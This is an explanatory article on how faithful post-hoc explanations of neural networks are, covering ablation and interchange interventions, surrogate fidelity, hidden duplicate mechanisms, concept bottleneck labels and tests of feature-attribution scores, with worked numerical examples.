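# Faithfulness and hidden duplication in post-hoc explanations of neural networks

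## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer writes. Engineers can read all of those numbers and still not know how the network reaches an answer. To fill that gap, people produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a network's behaviour made after training, for networks that were not built to be readable. A post-hoc explanation may be a table of scores, a simpler model, a map of internal parts or a paragraph of text. It is faithful to the degree that it matches how the network computes its outputs.

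In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, which he described as some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. According to Lipton, a post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing this mechanism. For instance, a diagnostic model may help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases. But a reader can easily take such an explanation for a description of the mechanism, which it may not be.

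### What a network computes

A picture, a sentence or a loan application enters a network as a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through an activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's results as its input, and the last layer produces the network's output.

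Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two positive numbers, a and b, and returns the larger:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
- output = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the three neurons output 2, 0 and 8, and half their total is 5, the larger input. This works for every pair because the sum of two numbers plus the difference between them is twice the larger number.

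Language models have more kinds of parts. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a list of numbers for each token that acts as a running sum. Attention heads fetch information from other tokens and add it to this sum. Layers of ordinary neurons take the sum at a single token as input and add their results to it. Each component therefore works on the sum that earlier components have produced. At the end, the network converts the sum at the last token into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that the product people use is a larger system, which picks tokens from those probabilities and may also call tools. An explanation of the network alone covers only part of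 that system.

Researchers often measure a behaviour by a logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a competing one. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the network gives "Paris" a score of 14 and "Rome" a score of 9. The logit difference is 5. If disabling an attention head lowers it to 2, the correct answer's lead has shrunk by 3 points.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

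Disabling a head is an example of ablation, in which an experimenter replaces a component's value with something uninformative. A component is any part of the network that can be altered alone, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience and list the usual replacements: zero, the component's average over a set of inputs, or its value on a different input. Some researchers add random noise instead.

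In the small network above, setting h₁ to zero during the run on 5 and 3 lowers the output from 5 to 4. The same ablation during a run on 3 and 5 has no effect, because h₁ is already zero. An ablation result therefore may not hold for inputs other than those tested. It can also show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component contributes.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, records the values of one or more components, and copies them into a run on another input, the base. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the network's output for the base input when those components take the values they would have on the source. Many papers call the same operation activation patching.

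In the small network, suppose the source run is on 9 and 1, where h₁ is 8. Copying that value into the run on 5 and 3 changes the output to (8 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8. If h₁ carried only whether the first number is larger, the copy would have made no difference, because the first number is larger in both pairs. So h₁ carries how much larger the first number is. Setting h₁ to zero would not have distinguished between these two possibilities.

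### Four kinds of explanation

Imagine a network that scores loan applications and turns down an applicant who has missed several payments.

An attribution assigns each input feature a share of the score, such as −0.7 for the missed payments and +0.2 for income. It can also assign shares to internal components. For images, an attribution is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Lipton warned that such a map is local, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

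A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone trains to imitate the network and then reads in its place. For the loan network, it could be a decision tree with three questions, the first about missed payments. Some surrogates imitate the network only on inputs close to one particular input. LIME, a popular method of this kind, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on those nearby inputs.

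A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out a behaviour. Here it might be two early neurons that respond to missed payments and a later neuron that combines their outputs and lowers the score.

A written summary gives the reason in words, such as "The application failed because of recent late payments." The part of the system that writes this sentence may not be the part that made the decision. Lipton described work by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model was trained to produce explanations like those of human players. Its explanations could therefore sound right without describing how the first model chose.

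All four accounts of the refused loan point to missed payments, but they imply different things about the network. Only the circuit identifies which part of the network does the computation. The decision tree could predict very accurately which applications the network refuses even if nothing in the network resembles the tree's three questions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from faithfulness, crediting earlier work by Herman, and criticized many authors for confusing the two. In their main example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because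 the judge has no reason to doubt it.

An explanation that helps people work better is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

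They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right for large trained networks, but it is too strong for hand-built networks, like the one that returns the larger of two numbers, where a person can compare the explanation with the known mechanism.

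Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier it is usually a percentage. For LIME, Geiger and colleagues write it as an average distance between outputs, so that a lower value means closer agreement. With f for the network, g for the surrogate and N for the set of nearby inputs:

(1 / |N|) × Σ distance(f(x), g(x)), summed over every x in N

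The formula doesn't refer to the internals of either model, so LIME would give the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, presents this as an advantage because the method then works on any model. It is a limitation for a reader who wants to know how the network computes its answers.

Researchers don't use the word "faithful" consistently. Those who study circuits often call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that behavioural faithfulness and define a stronger property, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation E gives an intermediate result sᵢ for each layer i of a model M, and M has its own activations xᵢ at that layer. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ. An explanation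 whose intermediate results differ greatly from the model's activations therefore has low explanatory faithfulness, even if its outputs always match the model's.

The phrase "to the extent that" in the definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two, and finding one counter-example per method teaches little. They proposed judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness, which could differ between tasks and between regions of the input space. However, the word "closely" in the definition doesn't specify how to measure that degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and say that how much precision an explanation needs, and by what measure, depends on what its user wants to do with it. Someone certifying a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone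 who wants a rough way to steer it.

### Three standards, from weak to strong

An explanation can get a program's output right and still describe the wrong process, as two sorting programs show. Bubble sort goes through a list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass needs no swaps. Selection sort finds the smallest item and swaps it into first place, then does the same for second place with the remaining items, and so on. Given the list 7, 4, 9, 2, both return 2, 4, 7, 9. But after one pass of bubble sort the list is 4, 7, 2, 9, while after the first swap of selection sort it is 2, 4, 9, 7.

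**The same outputs on tested inputs.** Explaining the selection sort program as a bubble sort meets this standard, because both produce the same sorted list on every test. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, rank agreement of outputs as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. Neural networks with different weights or different architectures can also produce identical outputs, according to *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023).

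Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness nevertheless assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The sorting programs are a counterexample to this assumption.

**Faithfulness can mean producing the same outputs even when someone alters the internals.** Suppose we stop each program after its first round and overwrite the last number in its working list with a 1. Bubble sort now has 4, 7, 2, 1 and goes on to return 1, 2, 4, 7. Selection sort has 2, 4, 9, 1 and never looks at first place again, so it returns 2, 1, 4, 9, which is out of order. Ordinary testing would never have shown this difference, because both programs sort correctly when nobody alters their working lists.

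Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that when two candidate models differ only in situations that never occur in the observed data, more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart, but an intervention may.

The usual intervention on a neural network is the interchange, which replaces the values of some neurons during a run on one input (the base) with their values from a run on another (the source). Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed explanation is that the network checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. Suppose the first pair in the base matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". If the first-pair result is replaced with one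 from a source whose first pair does not match, the answer under the explanation becomes "true". A network that works this way must also switch to "true" when the experimenter copies over the values of the corresponding neurons. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the explanation agree. With three shapes in four places, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, few enough to check them all. Geiger and colleagues had built their network by hand to follow the three steps, and it agreed with the explanation every time.

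Nobody can try every swap on a large network, and the result depends on which swaps the experimenter chose and which explanations were candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a certificate that all the remaining candidates agree with the true system on every permitted intervention within a set limit, but it holds only if the true system was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied, certificates covering that unit could fail without warning. Twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of those certificates.

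To be faithful in the sense of following **the same steps**, an explanation must go through the same intermediate results as the network, in the corresponding places, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires. It must also have a stated level of detail. Geiger and colleagues show this by simplifying bubble sort in stages. They first drop the individual comparisons and keep the state of the list after each pass. They finally keep only the unsorted input and the sorted output, and at that level bubble sort and selection sort are the same program.

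A third program shows how an explanation can still miss a backup mechanism. The program runs bubble sort on one copy of the list and selection sort on another, and returns the selection sort's result only if the bubble sort's is missing. The explanation "It is a bubble sort" is correct about every output, and even predicts what happens when someone overwrites a number in the first copy. It fails only when someone erases that copy and the program still returns a sorted list. Sohail and Ali discuss programs with superfluous calculations and suggest removing code that never affects the result before comparing them. The second sort would not count as superfluous, because it determines the result when the first one fails.

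Hidden duplication occurs when a network implements the same logic in two or more places but the explanation shows only one. If someone edits that place, another copy may continue to produce the behaviour. Someone who certifies the network based on the explanation has examined only part of what can produce its answers.

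## Does a simpler model that matches the outputs share the network's logic?

A simpler model that matches the network's outputs does not necessarily share its logic, since different procedures can produce the same outputs, as the two sorting programs did. A close match helps people predict what the network will do on inputs like those they tested. To conclude that the two models work alike, they need further evidence, such as how both respond to changes in the input.

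### How people train and score a surrogate

To make a surrogate for a loan network, an analyst collects applications, runs the network on each one and records its answers. The analyst then fits a simpler model to those answers, ignoring whether the borrowers repaid. Common choices are a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order) and a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Finally, the analyst runs both models on applications not used in the fitting and counts how often they agree.

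With f for the network, g for the surrogate and X for the test applications, the global fidelity of a surrogate for a classifier is:

fidelity = (number of x in X for which g(x) = f(x)) / |X|

The true outcomes don't appear in this formula, so a surrogate that copies all of the network's mistakes scores 100%.

The percentage can also make a poor surrogate look good when one answer is much more common than the other. If the network approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 90% fidelity. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses a stricter measure for two-way decisions, the F₁ score. For refusals, this is twice the number of applicants whom both models refuse, divided by the network's refusals plus the surrogate's refusals. The surrogate that approves everyone scores zero because it shares no refusals with the network.

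Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, an early extraction method, in the 1990s, when general methods for understanding what a trained network had learned were lacking, according to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022). An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples each time it splits a branch. According to *X-TREPAN* (2015), TREPAN avoids this by counting the examples that reach a branching point and querying the network for more if there are too few. It then chooses a test for that point and next expands whichever part of the tree would add most to fidelity. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that its tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". A recent successor in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) queries language models in a similar way and uses learning theory to estimate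 how many examples and branches the tree needs.

LIME, the local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, gets its nearby inputs by altering the input x, for instance by deleting random words from a text. It runs the network on each altered copy z, then chooses the linear model g that minimizes a weighted loss plus a penalty for complexity:

- loss = Σ w(x, z) × (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the copies z
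- w(x, z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02, so the distant copy hardly affects the explanation. Because the analyst chooses σ, two analysts can get different explanations of the same decision.

A local surrogate can be nonlinear. *LIMEtree* (2020), for example, fits trees to simplified images in which each segment is either present or hidden. With no limit on depth, the trees reached perfect fidelity on 100 random images, because a tree can grow a separate leaf for every combination of segments. A tree that does this is a table of the network's answers and doesn't describe a procedure for reaching them.

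### How a 97% match can hide a second rule

Suppose an analyst extracts a tree that refuses any applicant with two or more missed payments. The tree and the network agree on 970 of 1,000 test cases. All 30 disagreements fall among 40 applicants who recently became self-employed. For them, the network ignores missed payments and compares the loan size with their income.

| Applicants | Cases | Same decision | Fidelity |
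|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Recently self-employed | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 960 | 100% |

The tree describes one of the network's two rules well and leaves out the other. A self-employed applicant who reads it will probably get the wrong reason for a refusal, and may pay off old debts when asking for a smaller loan would have worked. A spot check can easily miss the problem, since someone who compares the two models on 20 random cases has about a 54% chance of seeing no disagreement.

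Testing a surrogate on a different set of inputs may not help much. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measured the fidelity of surrogates for random forests, large collections of decision trees, on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of each feature. Average fidelity was often very close on the two sets. But an average over either set can hide a small group of inputs where the surrogate fails.

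It is more useful to list the disagreements and look for what they have in common. This would quickly point to the self-employed applicants, because their rule changes some decisions, but it would not reveal duplicated units that leave every output unchanged.

Another check is whether both models rely on the same features. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this among its evaluation methods as internal fidelity. The evaluator computes attributions for both models on the same inputs and measures how much their top features overlap. For the 40 applicants in the loan example, "missed payments" would rank high for the tree but not for the network. The comparison is only as reliable as the attribution method.

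### Agreement on every possible input

A stricter standard than 97% is agreement on every possible input, not just those collected. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes how researchers enforce this standard when they shrink a collection of decision trees. A program proposes a smaller model, and a solver searches for an input on which the two models disagree. If the solver finds one, the program adds it as a constraint and proposes another model. The process ends when the solver proves that no such input exists.

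Some researchers relax the requirement to shrink the model further. According to Vidal and Ferry, one version requires agreement only on inputs that resemble the data, and another only where the original model is also confident. The relaxed standards could again allow the loan tree's failure if the self-employed applicants are unusual or the network is unsure about them.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network with ReLU activations also has an exact surrogate, a tree that gives the same output on all inputs. Once we know which neurons are on (not set to zero by ReLU), the rest of the computation is linear, so the tree's branches determine which neurons are on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that case.

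Take the earlier network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

- If a is greater than b, then h₁ = a − b, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = a + b. The output is (a − b + a + b) / 2 = a.
- If b is greater than a, then h₁ = 0, h₂ = b − a and h₃ = a + b. The output is (b − a + a + b) / 2 = b.

The exact tree checks whether a is greater than b, and returns a if it is and b otherwise. Its output is correct for every pair of numbers, but it leaves out the sum a + b, which the network always computes. The tree also gives no basis for predicting what happens when h₃ is ablated. Even perfect fidelity therefore meets only the weakest of the three standards for faithfulness, matching the network's outputs.

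Exact trees can also become too large to read. A network with 20 neurons has up to 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, although many may never occur. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all these cases as a challenge. The trees are more practical for small networks that control machines. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts such controllers into trees so that engineers can verify their behaviour faster.

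### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

When a surrogate can't match the network exactly, it may agree with the network on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by simplifying only one part of a network.

Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the string. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers for different positions. They compressed these lists to as few as four dimensions, keeping the directions in which the numbers varied most.

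The compressed model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed model often gave a different answer. The compression seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth, but lose finer detail that the original needed for new patterns.

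A different simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone who studied the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

The results on computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java functions and then compressed one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it didn't clearly fall on Java functions with deeper nesting. The largest effect came from compressing a head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the function. When the next character belonged to a repeated name, agreement fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

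The experiments used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They still show that high fidelity on familiar data doesn't guarantee high fidelity elsewhere, which also matters for surrogates that replace whole layers. But we can't infer from them how large the gap would be in a current language model.

### When errors in the training labels matter

The surrogates so far learned from the network's own answers. Some explanations also need labels from another source, and those labels may be wrong. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model, for example, keeps most of a trained image network unchanged, converts the network's activations into scores for concepts such as "striped" or "yellow belly", and classifies the image from those scores alone. Learning the conversion requires concept labels for many images. Few datasets have them, so developers often generate surrogate labels with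 a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that simplifying a network into readable concepts inevitably loses some faithfulness.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied when wrong labels do harm in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call the conversion faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images it will be used for. Faithfulness in this sense concerns whether a score labelled "boat" tracks boats, not whether the conversion follows the network's own steps.

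Random labelling errors may do little damage. Suppose a labeller flips a quarter of the yes-or-no labels at random. Images with a boat are still labelled "boat" 75% of the time, and images without one only 25% of the time, so training can still separate them. But if the labeller writes "boat" whenever there is water, the conversion learns to detect water instead.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference as a condition on the label error, which is the surrogate label minus the true label. The errors leave the training result unchanged if, for every activation in the network:

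average over all images of (label error × activation) = 0

This holds when the labels are accurate, or when their errors are unrelated to anything the network's activations represent.

They tested this on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts they knew. With random errors in 25% of the labels, the conversion still identified 98% of concepts correctly. It identified only 56% with labels from CLIP, a vision-language model, and 85% with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector.

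The final classification was at least 99% accurate in all three cases, which hid the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues exposed it by replacing the trained classifier with one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Accuracy was still 98% with the random errors, but fell to 54% with CLIP's labels and 4% with Grounding DINO's, close to the 3% expected from guessing. The trained classifiers had evidently learned to recover the right class from scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, concept scores based on random directions performed about as well as scores based on named concepts.

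Even with correct labels, the conversion needs to learn its concepts from the right kind of image. When it learned them from abstract patterns, it was 98% accurate on those patterns but 77% accurate on the shapes. Replacing the trained classifier with the correct rule lowered accuracy to 21%.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing a labeller by the correlation between label errors and activations. This criterion needs care, because Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP) but the worst result under the correct rule.

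### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Many widely used language models are available only through a paid interface that hides their activations. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope that their findings apply to the closed one. The open model is then a surrogate, although it was not trained to imitate the closed one.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question they recorded the model's log-odds, which equal the logit difference between its two possible answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This gave them two measures for each pair of models, both based on r², a squared correlation that runs from 0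 to 1:

- Prediction fidelity = r² between the two models' log-odds.
- Attribution fidelity = r² between the changes in their log-odds after the same deletions.

Median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Models often seem to give the same answer even when their attributions point to different parts of the text.

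But much of the gap comes from the way prediction fidelity works. Two models that usually get the answer right will both have high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". That alone produces a strong correlation, even if the models' confidence varies in unrelated ways within each group. The gap shrinks or reverses when Chlenski and colleagues consider each group separately:

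| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The results show that the models' attributions agree only to a limited extent, but not that their outputs agree more closely than their attributions. The median attribution fidelity is about half the highest attainable value, which repeated measurements put at 0.913 or more.

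Models with similar attention patterns, which record how much a model draws on each part of the text, did not necessarily have similar attributions either. Among the open models, the median agreement between average attention patterns was 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

An open model can still help predict what matters to a closed one on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, its prediction was correct 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap and 29% for guessing. On the other questions, it was correct 47% of the time. A researcher can identify the more predictable questions using the open model alone.

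The study covers tasks with a fixed set of answers, not longer generated text. It leaves out the GPT-5 and Claude families because their interfaces don't provide the probabilities the method requires.

### Should the readable model replace the network?

People often use a surrogate to learn why a network predicts so well, but a surrogate can have high fidelity and still fail to capture what makes the network better than a simple model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that predict numbers. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a linear model and a network on the data, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's predictions.

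He measured the surrogate's fidelity with a linearity score, λ. With f for the network and g for the best linear surrogate:

λ(f) = 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x)

R² measures how well the surrogate fits the network. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's predictions exactly, and an R² near 0 means it does no better than always giving their average. R² computed against the true values instead measures each model's accuracy.

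On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a linearity score of 0.92, meaning it captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. But its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed.

The surrogate predictably did worse than the ordinary linear model, because both are linear and fitting directly to the data gives the linear model with the smallest squared error on that data. The size of the shortfall is more surprising, although it comes from one small network on one dataset.

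A second experiment showed that fidelity can stay nearly the same while the surrogate's accuracy relative to the network changes. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in middle-income areas, then tested it both there and in the highest-income areas. The linearity score was 0.651 in the middle-income areas and 0.675 in the highest-income areas. The network was more accurate in the middle-income areas, with a typical error of 0.519 against the surrogate's 0.718, but the surrogate was more accurate in the highest-income areas, with an error of 0.841 against the network's 0.927.

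If a linear model trained on the data can beat a linear surrogate, why explain a network with a surrogate at all? Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models that are readable by design for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that a surrogate that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary, while any other surrogate is wrong about some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features such as age and number of past offences.

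Many different models often predict almost equally well on the same task, which supports her view. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and Vidal and Ferry point out that where it occurs, people can choose a readable model without giving up performance.

One reply is that such a model doesn't always exist. Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where possible, but say that more complex models predict better in many situations. Even the best possible single decision tree is rarely competitive on complex tasks. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, replacing the network with the ordinary linear model would lower R² from 0.87 to 0.78. Someone might still find a different readable model that closes that gap.

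Lipton had also argued, before Rudin's paper, that trees, rule lists and linear models are readable only while they are small. A tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact network. A new model also cannot explain decisions the network has already made. An investigator who wants to know why a bank's network refused someone last year has to study that network.

Rudin's argument is strongest when an organization is choosing a model for a modest table of data. The organization should try a readable model first and have to show what it gains from anything more complex. Her argument is much less useful to people reviewing a network already in use, or a language model for which no readable alternative performs nearly as well.

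### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Scientists sometimes explain a network to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate network and a faithful explanation of it don't necessarily reveal how the disease works. Accuracy measures how well the network's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Neither measures whether the network reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes.

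Their first example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image, and swapping those markers between images confirmed this. The markers helped because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps described the networks correctly, but recognizing that the markers had nothing to do with the disease required knowledge of X-rays and of where these images came from.

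Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it wouldn't expose one that worked everywhere. Oh and Jin imagine that sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that reads posture and one that reads signs of disease would then make the same predictions for every patient anyone could test. To separate them, a researcher would have to create an exception, for example by imaging all patients in the same position. But the researcher would first need to suspect that the network reads posture, and measuring accuracy and faithfulness would give no reason to suspect it.

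Even if a network is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut, its mechanism may still differ from the one that produces the same results in nature.

Oh and Jin accept that if scientists build known causes into a network before training it, a faithful explanation of that network may describe the world correctly. But the part it describes correctly is the part the scientists put in, and the network can still carry out each step in its own way. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of accurate networks can suggest hypotheses about the world, which scientists must support with other evidence.

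This limit matters less to someone reviewing the network itself. A hospital deciding whether to buy the X-ray system needs to know that it reads the side markers, regardless of what that reveals about the disease.

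## How are scores that credit input features tested?

People test scores that credit input features, such as words or pixels, by deleting parts of the input, randomizing the network's weights, or checking what a reader can predict from the scores. These tests expose some unfaithful methods, but they cannot confirm that the scores are right, because nobody knows the correct scores for a large trained network. Most metrics therefore give only a rough comparison of methods, according to *XAI-Units* (2025).

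### Three ways to calculate the scores

Consider a tiny network that estimates the probability that a film review is positive. It looks for three words. Let e, s and u equal 1 if "excellent", "superb" and "funny" are present, and 0 if they are absent:

f = 0.25 + 0.60 × min(1, e + s) + 0.05 × u

A review with all three words gets 0.90. Having "excellent", "superb" or both adds 0.60. A single ReLU neuron can compute this part, because min(1, e + s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − e − s), where e and s are 1 if "excellent" and "superb", respectively, are present and 0 if not.

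A gradient score is the slope of the output when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

gradientⱼ(x) = ∂f/∂xⱼ, measured at the input x

For the review with all three words, the gradient for "excellent" is 0 because e + s is already well past the limit of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term gradient saturation for this problem, where a feature matters but the slope at the input is close to zero.

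Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline b, here an empty review, to the input:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Along this path, the slope for "excellent" is 0.60 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its score is 0.30.

Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. They record how much the output changes when feature j switches, and average that change over every possible order of the n features:

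Shapleyⱼ(x) = (1 / n!) × Σ (f just after j switches − f just before), summed over all orders

"Excellent" adds 0.60 if it switches before "superb" and nothing if it switches after. Each case happens in half of the orders, so the word's score is again 0.30.

| Word | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Drop when deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
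| "superb" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "funny" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in this review, while the other two methods divide up the difference in output between this review and an empty one.

### Deletion tests

If an explanation names the words that matter, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into widely used metrics. With R for the chosen words:

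- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone). Lower is better.

Suppose an explanation of the review highlights "excellent" and "superb". The probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the two words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, but an explanation that highlighted punctuation would score badly on both, because punctuation doesn't affect this network's output.

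Other versions delete features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measure how quickly the output falls. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add features back in the same order.

### When two words carry the same information

Deletion tests can fail when the input repeats information. Deleting "excellent" alone leaves the probability at 0.90 because "superb" is still there, and deleting "superb" alone has no effect either. Someone who tests one word at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they account for most of the result.

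Redundancy can also make the two metrics disagree about which explanation is better:

| Chosen words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" and "superb" | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "excellent" | 0 | 0.05 |
| "funny" | 0.05 | 0.60 |

By comprehensiveness, "funny" is a slightly better one-word explanation than "excellent". By sufficiency, it is much worse.

Real reviews probably contain a lot of this repetition. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deleted the top-scoring 10% of the words in film reviews, and the model's average confidence in its original answer was still 77.7%. We can't tell from comprehensiveness alone whether the wrong words scored highest or the rest of the review made the same point again.

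The same ambiguity arises with images. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, argue that when someone covers part of a picture, a network may rely on other cues and give the same answer. The covered part may then score low because it is redundant, not because it is irrelevant.

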